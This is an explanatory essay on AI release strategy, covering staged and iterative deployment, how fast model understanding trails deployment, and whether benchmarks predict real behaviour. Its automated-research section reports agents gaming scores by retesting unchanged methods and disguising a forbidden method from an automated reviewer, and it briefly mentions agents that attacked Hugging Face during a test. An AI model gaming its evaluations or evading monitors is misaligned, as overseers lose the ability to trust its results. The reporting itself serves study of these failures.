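OpenAI first released a language model in steps in 2019. The model, GPT-2, could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, and OpenAI worried that people would use it maliciously. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's solution, staged release, which leaves time between versions to analyse risks and benefits. OpenAI's six-month follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019), lists the first three versions: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in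 August. The full version, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November.

By August, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the published versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Two graduate students at Brown University had replicated it without any background in language modelling. Withholding the full model had therefore delayed others' access to it by about six months at most.

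OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Safety work then meant practising for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example, an account that angered one of the people involved. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

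Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that the company was rewriting history. He said the release was already an example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. This approach, he said, didn't depend on expecting a sudden leap. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a model, requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

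The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage, since OpenAI did publish GPT-2 one version at a time and study each before releasing the next. The company's account also has some support. When OpenAI published the full model, it said that it had completed the staged release partly to give developers of future powerful models a test case, which does sound like practice. A year after the dispute, Sam Altman gave a third version in *Our principles* (2026). He called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment. That concedes Brundage's main historical point, because it makes GPT-2 the origin of the strategy rather than an example of the thinking that the strategy replaced.

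In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with the full model, and the staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still change its plans for the rest. That caution was reasonable even if the feared harms did not appear.

### Whether lessons carry over

Iterative deployment can make the next system safer only if lessons from the present one still apply to it. OpenAI thinks they will because it sees progress as continuous. But abilities can improve smoothly on one measure and suddenly on another. Suppose that a task, such as breaking into a company's network, requires an AI agent to take 50 equally difficult steps in a row without a mistake. If the agent gets a single step right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.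 At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 61%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore take the agent from nearly useless to fairly reliable on the whole task.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be so similar to their predecessors. The company's history partly supports his doubt. Each published version of GPT-2 was two to three times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but OpenAI's early research on misuse, including work on GPT-2, had not prepared it for much of what people tried to do with GPT-3.

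A company can partly answer Trager by releasing models more often, but it cannot ensure that its safeguards will keep working. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but he expects some future models to differ so much that existing safeguards fail or no longer match the threats. He thinks the strategy is worthwhile only if developers also use it to learn when to stop. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4's bias towards probable answers persisted in o1, but Pachocki says that monitoring a model's written reasoning has become less reliable.

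OpenAI has reservations about the premise. In 2023 it wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also promised in 2023 to change its plans significantly if the risks of deployment outweighed the benefits. It did not specify then how it would judge this, but it later adopted written criteria for release, called the Preparedness Framework.

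### Competition and wide access

Developers also argue that holding back a model achieves little if somebody else releases a similar one. In March 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that other developers would not put the same safety limits on their models as OpenAI did (Mollman, 2023). Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, applied the argument to countries. He told Brunswick Review (2025) that he agreed with Vladimir Putin that whoever wins the contest over AI "wins the world".

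Others replicated GPT-2 quickly, which gives the argument some force. But releasing a model also intensifies the competition. Mowshowitz says that ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on language models, and he notes that rivals can learn from a released model by imitating its outputs. A company that releases early because of its competitors gives them a reason to do the same. Rules that applied to every company would weaken this reason. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman urged governments to set global standards for deploying AI and not to leave control to companies like his.

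The argument for wide access is about fairness. In *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), Lehane points out that railways, electricity and the internet brought great progress but left deep inequalities, and he proposes treating access to AI as a right. Altman writes in *Our principles* that a few companies could hold most of the power if they kept the most capable systems to themselves.

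Wide access also makes money for OpenAI, as The Decoder points out in its headline *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business*. In *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter from August 2026, OpenAI itself describes a cycle in which more users bring in more revenue, which pays for the computing power to build better models. The profit motive doesn't make the argument wrong, since people can benefit from a product that somebody sells them. A more serious problem is that access to a model doesn't give people control over it. If a billion people use a model that runs on one company's servers, the company still decides what the model will do and whether they may keep using it.

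### Outside study and published weights

Before a company releases a system, the only outside scientists who can experiment on it are the few the company invites, whereas anyone can run behavioural experiments after a public release. Lewis and Mitchell were able to show that GPT models struggled with altered alphabets because they could put their own questions to the models. Such work often comes from researchers whom a company would not have thought to invite, asking questions that its own staff had no reason to ask. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that external research was vital to its understanding of its models, and offered researchers subsidised access.

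Representational analysis needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's workspace experiments on Claude. Published weights also make replication easier, because a downloaded copy does not change. If a company alters or withdraws a model that it runs on its own servers, outsiders can no longer repeat earlier experiments on it.

OpenAI used a version of this argument when it published the full GPT-2, releasing the weights to help people detect text generated by the model. With the weights, a researcher can calculate the probability the model assigns to each word of a passage. A passage made up almost entirely of high-probability words is more likely to have come from the model.

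However, publishing weights removes much of what makes gradual release safe, since the developer can no longer monitor or correct the copies. Leicht notes in *Locked Down* that users can also train a model's guardrails out of it. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that anyone who shares the weights of an increasingly capable model should first consider how a malicious person could modify it. Mowshowitz thinks a company can responsibly move much faster when it keeps the weights, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

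The need for outside study is thus a strong argument for giving researchers access to models, but a weaker one for publishing them. A company could let independent researchers examine a model's activity on its own premises, but Mowshowitz reports that laboratories are restricting their embedded evaluators, which suggests that researchers could not count on this. Another compromise is to publish a smaller or older model and keep the newest one private, as OpenAI did during most of 2019. Researchers could then examine the published model in full, but their findings would apply to the private one only if lessons carry over between models, which iterative deployment also assumes.

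### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose most restrictions on release, but they don't share the companies' view of what AI is. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and describes it as a very important tool that people can keep under control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing their habits to use them. Factories gained little from electric motors until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benefits and risks come from deployment,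 so they expect society to have decades to adjust.

They also doubt that anyone can judge the risks well in advance. One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so some of its predictions depended on doctors having already spotted the problem.

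This case supports both sides. The tests did not show how the tool would perform in use, but someone who examined what the tool relied on could have found the fault before any hospital installed it. This kind of check would be much harder on a large language model, which has no short list of inputs to inspect.

Because prediction is difficult, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They recommend placing most defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish an advertisement from part of a fraud. Training it to refuse would block honest users, whereas email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create a single point of failure and leave only those companies'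 researchers with the deep access that safety research needs.

They still want limits on what companies can release. In their account of self-driving cars, Waymo deployed cautiously and became the leader in safety, while Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind. Each round of driving produced data for the next, but safety limited how quickly companies could expand, and the process took more than two decades. This is probably the best example of step-by-step release working as its supporters intend. It depended on regulators who could take a company's cars off the road, and on accidents that people could easily trace to the company responsible. Harm from chatbots is often harder to trace, because it is difficult to establish how much a chatbot contributed to someone's bad decision.

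Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with OpenAI on several points. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Lehane describes a contest that one country will win, but Narayanan and Kapoor see little sign of countries rushing to adopt AI carelessly and think that regulation can restrain races between companies. They also want control spread among many developers, users and regulators, partly through published weights. They concede that this policy could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if such a system turned out to be possible.

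Their confidence that a misaligned system would fail early is harder to accept after July 2026. They argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that month were taking part in a test, and nobody had trusted them with any important decision.

In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change their habits. They accept that AI could temporarily give attackers the advantage, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk, and that restricting access might help briefly. But they estimate that models with published weights are only months behind the best private ones, so they want governments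 to use those months to strengthen defences.

Relying on resilience is sensible if governments act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has a poor record on this. They see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody still has to pay to protect hospitals. If companies release models assuming that society is preparing for them, and it is not, the public bears the risk without the protection.

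### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI has adopted some of the same language. In *Our principles*, Altman presents resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment. He writes that society has to understand and adapt to each new level of ability, and that no laboratory can ensure a good outcome alone. For example, a very capable model might help someone create a new pathogen, so society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026), which came from Lehane's global affairs side in June, lists resilience as a guiding principle. Wojciech Zaremba calls resilience the work of a generation in *Resilience in the age of AI*, and the company's charitable foundation has made it a major programme.

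Altman says resilience is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and some of his other commitments are close to the case for understanding systems before releasing them. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also writes that OpenAI will err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence accumulates. If the company does this, the burden of proof will be roughly where Brundage wanted it.

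In August 2026 OpenAI slowed some of its most advanced training, which included a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it intended to release. It also began applying safeguards earlier in training and to more of its internal testing. *Pacing our model development* says the aim is to ensure that the company's ability to understand, align and secure its systems "stays ahead of their capabilities", but does not explain how OpenAI would measure whether its understanding was ahead.

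## Is deployment moving faster than understanding?

OpenAI aims to keep its understanding ahead of its models' capabilities, which assumes that the two can be compared. People can measure deployment by counting new models, users and firms, but understanding has no comparable unit. This makes it hard to test the claim that understanding is falling behind.

### What each side would have to measure

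Deployment has a pace, which is how often developers release a better model, and a spread, which is how many people and firms use one. Either can be high while the other is low. A company could release a new model every week to the same few customers, or serve a billion people for years with the same model.

Counting explanations is a poor way to measure understanding, because nobody knows how many behaviours a model has and explanations come at different levels. A prediction of GPT-4's errors from its training goal and an account of how Claude adds two numbers are both explanations, but there is no sensible way to add them up. Even with a reliable count, it could be unclear whether understanding had grown. Suppose researchers can explain 10 of a model's 100 behaviours and, a year later, 30 of its successor's 600. They can explain three times as many behaviours, but the share they can explain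 has fallen from 10% to 5%.

Prediction is easier to score. Researchers could spend a fixed time with each new model and then estimate how likely it is to do various things in conditions they have not tried. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is

B = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the researchers gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% that a model will refuse a request adds 0.01 to the sum if the model refuses and 0.81 if it complies. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If the scores rose from one model to the next on equally hard questions, prediction would be getting worse. Developers do not routinely publish anything like this, and people would probably argue about whether the questions were equally hard.

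The time a careful study takes is a rougher proxy for understanding. It is measured in weeks, like the pace of release, so the two are easy to compare, but it does not capture how much the study explains.

### The pace of release

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Of those, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

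The count treats any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 led for 61 days in 2025, until GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 against its 150.0. The margin of error on GPT-5's score ran from about 147 to 156, so this was hardly a clear improvement. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The count also pools all developers, and any one of them takes the lead less often.

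Seven weeks is still a fair guide to how long the model in a study remains the best available. This figure doesn't measure how long a model stays in use, since many customers keep using older ones, and it leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

### The spread of use

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, according to OpenAI figures collected by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). On 2 December 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026).

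ChatGPT's user base is growing very fast, but the growth is no longer accelerating. It gained about 550 million weekly users in the year to October 2025 and about 400 million in the following year. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT neared a billion weekly users in July 2026, it was seven months behind OpenAI's projection.

User counts are a poor measure of how fast a new model reaches people, because most of those people already use the product, and OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT without anyone having to adopt anything. They also do not measure what people let the system do. OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots in September 2026 and extended them to its $20-a-month plan in December. Mediasat reports that a dot acts without a prompt and, with permission, can sign in to a user's website accounts. Someone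 who moves from asking for recipes to using such an agent still counts as one weekly user.

The best regular figures on firms' use of AI come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plotted the results by size of firm. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in September 2025, and about 30% did in February 2026. The two figures are not comparable, because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and started asking about "any of its business functions", which includes simple tasks such as drafting emails.

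AI use has risen more steadily under the broader question. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, charts the Census data and puts use among all firms at 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a consistent range of 17% to 20% between December and May. Among the largest firms, the average over six surveys had reached 40.7% by October. The next figures may be harder to interpret because an executive order has since led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence".

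Other surveys give very different figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on Census data for November 2025 to January 2026, finds that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

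Firms take up AI much more slowly than developers release new models, whichever survey is most accurate. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the best model would have changed six or seven times in the 11 months it took for use to rise by about seven percentage points. This supports the view in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption is gradual. Slow adoption gives researchers time to learn things that remain true from one model to the next, but not much time to study a particular model, because a firm that starts using AI in October 2026 will probably buy a recent one.

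### The time a careful study takes

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills involved in making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the main sequence of tasks, not a significant difference.

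The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost 34 weeks after the first session and 26 weeks after the last. By then each of the three companies was selling a newer model that scored well above the ones available when the trial began. These are Epoch AI's scores:

| Company | Model available in June 2025 | Model on sale by 18 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (143.1) | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) |
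| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.2) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) |
| OpenAI | o3 (147.1) | GPT-5.2 (153.8) |

The models changed even during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with five sessions left. Giving people the latest models made the trial more realistic, but the result describes a mixture of models instead of any one of them.

There is some reason to suspect that the newer models would have been more helpful at a laboratory bench, although a higher general score does not establish this. Participants struggled with a task that required analysing DNA sequences because the models often got the sequences wrong. Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialised for biology make far fewer such errors, and they expect novices to get better at using AI. For these reasons, they caution that the trial may not be suitable for estimating the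 worst that frontier models could do.

Such a trial would be hard to run much faster. Cells take days to grow, no matter how quickly a model responds. The researchers also registered their analysis in advance and kept the people assessing the samples from knowing which group had produced them. Skipping these steps would save time but leave less reason to trust the result.

The trial's lessons about study design will stay useful for longer. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group to finish the main sequence, but only 6.6% did. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models. The designers of the next trial will know to recruit more people or allow more time, whichever models they test.

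Cognitive studies show similar delays. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and the paper reporting its high scores on analogies appeared in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had updated GPT-3 in the meantime, so three years overstates the delay. OpenAI's o3 became available on 16 April 2025. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes results from Mitchell's group on the rules o3 used. Mitchell presented these results at the NeurIPS conference on 4 December. The paper was already out by then, but OpenAI had also released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

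Some studies are faster. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1 in the year it came out, and CogGym lets researchers run hundreds of existing experiments on a new model as soon as they have access to the model. Running a test can take only hours, but designing a good one and working out what the results mean takes much longer, as it did with Clever Hans and the infants who seemed to prefer helpers. Most studies therefore lag behind the best models, by a few weeks to several years. The lag matters a great deal for a figure such as the success rate of novices, but less for a finding that also holds for later models.

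### Research by AI systems

AI systems could shorten the delay by doing some of the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned such research to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models with public weights, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who is wrong. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

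The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 achieved half the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. If a method left even one benchmark no better than before, its total was zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing a single test.

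For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers had contributed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and on those the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The 28 people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

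In a further experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought that version's score on an automated audit of the ten behaviours to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten behaviours. Even so, the paper came out in August 2026, at most 14 weeks after Opus 4.8, which is quick compared with the biology trial.

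This is good evidence that researchers can repair known faults faster, but much weaker evidence that they understand the models better, because an agent can lower a deception score without finding out why the model deceived anyone. Before seeing the results, the agents wrote a short paper describing each method and the reasons for it, but they produced 1,601 of these papers. Reading them all at half an hour each would take one person about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Reading only the ten winning papers would take an afternoon, but would leave out most of the evidence about what does not work.

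Automated interpretability comes closer to explanation. In a common version, a language model reads passages in which a feature of a network is active and writes a description of the feature, such as "mentions of bridges". To test the description, a second model uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, and researchers compare the predictions with the network's actual activity. Researchers can describe far more features this way than people could name by hand.

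The test's result depends on which passages are used. If the Golden Gate is the only bridge they mention, the labels "mentions of bridges" and "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" will score equally well, although at most one is right. As with features named by hand, researchers still have to intervene on the feature to learn what it does.

### Checking explanations written by AI

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. They concentrate on the danger that agents doing their honest best could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither they nor anyone else notices. People would then trust a system that was not aligned. This danger differs from sabotage, and from a failure to find a solution, which people would at least know about. They argue that the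 risk is greatest in work where success has no clear definition and supervisors find it hard to judge the result.

Chen and colleagues agree about where the risk lies, and chose faults with existing benchmarks partly for that reason. Their agents still cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of the flagged attempts, the agent retested an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In a few, it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the automated reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result, and the researchers say their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The reviewer was built on Claude Opus 4.8, so it could share some of the agents' blind spots.

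If agents write 100 explanations a week and people can check only five, 95 go unchecked. People can still estimate how many explanations are wrong by checking a random sample. If they check 50 and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 6%, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. But this works only for mistakes that the checkers can recognise. If the checkers and the agents all rely on the same faulty test, every explanation in the sample could pass and still be wrong.

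Automation helps most where results are quick to check. Somebody can confirm in minutes that swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model changes its answer from 8 to 6, but checking a claim that a model will stay honest in situations nobody has tried takes much longer.

### Whether the lag is growing

Many researchers think that understanding is falling further behind. In a NeurIPS (2025) preview of invited talks, the computer scientist Yejin Choi says that scientific understanding of AI has not kept pace with engineering and that published findings often seem contradictory. Horvitz and West expect the gap to widen. These judgements deserve some weight, but they are not measurements. Mitchell says the study of networks' internal mechanisms is "still in its infancy", but the field could also be growing rapidly.

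Researchers have made progress, such as Anthropic's work on the unspoken steps in Claude's reasoning. But nobody knows whether newer methods explain a larger or smaller share of what newer models do than earlier methods explained in earlier models. As in the example of the 100 and 600 behaviours, researchers may be explaining more behaviours but a smaller share of the total.

The answer also depends on whether the lag is in time or in ability. If models improve at a rate r and a study takes a time L, the best model at publication is ahead of the one studied by

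gap = r × L

Between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic's score on Epoch AI's index rose by about a third of a point a week. At that rate, by the end of a 34-week study, the model it describes is about 11 points behind the latest one. If models improved twice as fast, that gap would double unless researchers finished the study in half the time.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took about half an hour, but more serious faults may appear only when an agent has been working for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. The lag between deployment and understanding may therefore shrink for short answers that a computer can score while it grows for agents that work unsupervised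 for days.

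## Do test results predict behaviour in use?

People who want models to be understood before release need test results to predict what a model will do in use, because otherwise waiting for more results gains them little. Whether tests predict behaviour also matters to supporters of gradual release. If tests do predict it, a company that skips them exposes the public to failures it could have found in the laboratory.

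Suppose that one model in ten would do serious harm in use, and that a test flags 90% of the harmful models and 10% of the harmless ones. Among the models that pass, the harmful share is

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9)

or about 1.2%. If the test caught only half of the harmful models, the share would be about 5.8%. If it flagged harmful and harmless models equally often, a pass would leave the risk at 10%, and the time spent on testing would have bought nothing.

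Nobody knows these rates for real models. Researchers have more often checked whether results on one test predict results on another. That is an easier standard to meet, since both tests may differ from real use in the same way.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, an expert recorded what it was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what evidence its makers gave that it worked.

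About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gets 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions and another gets 84%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so the second model could still be the weaker one.

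Reusing old exams causes a different problem. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, not the tests that companies run privately before a release. Its percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

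A badly designed benchmark might still rank models correctly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined benchmark rankings in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from benchmarks for something else, such as reasoning. The researchers excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, then calculated rank correlations for the rest.

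Scores on ability benchmarks correlated with one another, but "knowledge" benchmarks correlated with "reasoning" benchmarks about as well as with other knowledge benchmarks. A high score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a separate reasoning skill. Many pairs of safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, whether bias, detection of unsafe content or refusal of harmful requests, had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues caution that the measurements may not be at fault, because a word such as "bias" may cover several different things. Either way, a buyer cannot assume that a model that did well on one bias benchmark would do well on another.

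BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided. In one, a man and a woman go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so they could mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

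The scoring method also affected the rankings. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another language model, tended to rank models similarly. In one analysis, a shared format predicted this similarity about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. This could happen if, for example, the marking model gave higher marks to long, confident answers, because models that write that way would then do well on every benchmark it marks, whatever the subject.

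### Whether human theories of ability fit models

Psychologists also have many imperfect tests, and they often explain the scores by a few underlying abilities. In the simplest version, called a factor model,

score = (weight₁ × ability₁) + (weight₂ × ability₂) + … + error

An algebra test might put a large weight on quantitative ability and a small one on verbal ability. The researchers estimate the weights and abilities from the correlations between tests. If models had stable abilities of this kind, a developer could use them to predict success on a task that nobody had tried.

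*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, examined whether the approach carries over to language models. It used scores from a public leaderboard for 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Psychologists might call such a factor in people general intelligence, and an earlier study of language models had called its own version "artificial general ability".

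Kearns thinks the factor mostly reflects a model's size (its number of weights). Size is a design setting that improves a model's scores on nearly every test, and people have no equivalent. When the analysis allowed size to influence the abilities, it found three factors instead of one dominant one, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns therefore warns against applying whole theories of human ability to models, such as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy.

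The warning is sensible, but size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, so "stand-in" may be too strong. The evidence for the replacement is weaker. Kearns left out each task in turn, fitted the model to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the main rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task about sequences of events.

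### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used human psychology to describe tasks, without assuming that models share the structure of human abilities. They wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. Eleven concern thinking skills, such as logical reasoning or working out what someone else believes, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, since ten easy sums take longer than one but need no more skill at arithmetic.

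A language model rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question has a demand of 4, the likely prediction is that the model will fail, and the gap between the two levels gives a reason.

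To make more precise predictions, the researchers trained a classifier on the ratings and on which questions each model had answered correctly. They evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The classifier averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen and 0.75 on entire benchmarks it had not seen. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but dropped to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The scales evidently capture something that carries over to new tasks. But the classifier's predictions still got worse as the questions became less familiar, and many requests from real users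 don't resemble any benchmark. The decline on unseen benchmarks was also largest for reasoning models, which have since become standard. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a shortage of varied and very hard questions, which more data could correct.

*Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, claims in its summary, *ADeLe*, about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the 2025 version of the paper are AUROCs of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones.

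The paper's AUROC figures are impressive, but they are not percentages of correct predictions. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so somebody who predicted success every time would be right 84% of the time. They would still score an AUROC of only 0.5, because their predictions would not distinguish any question from another.

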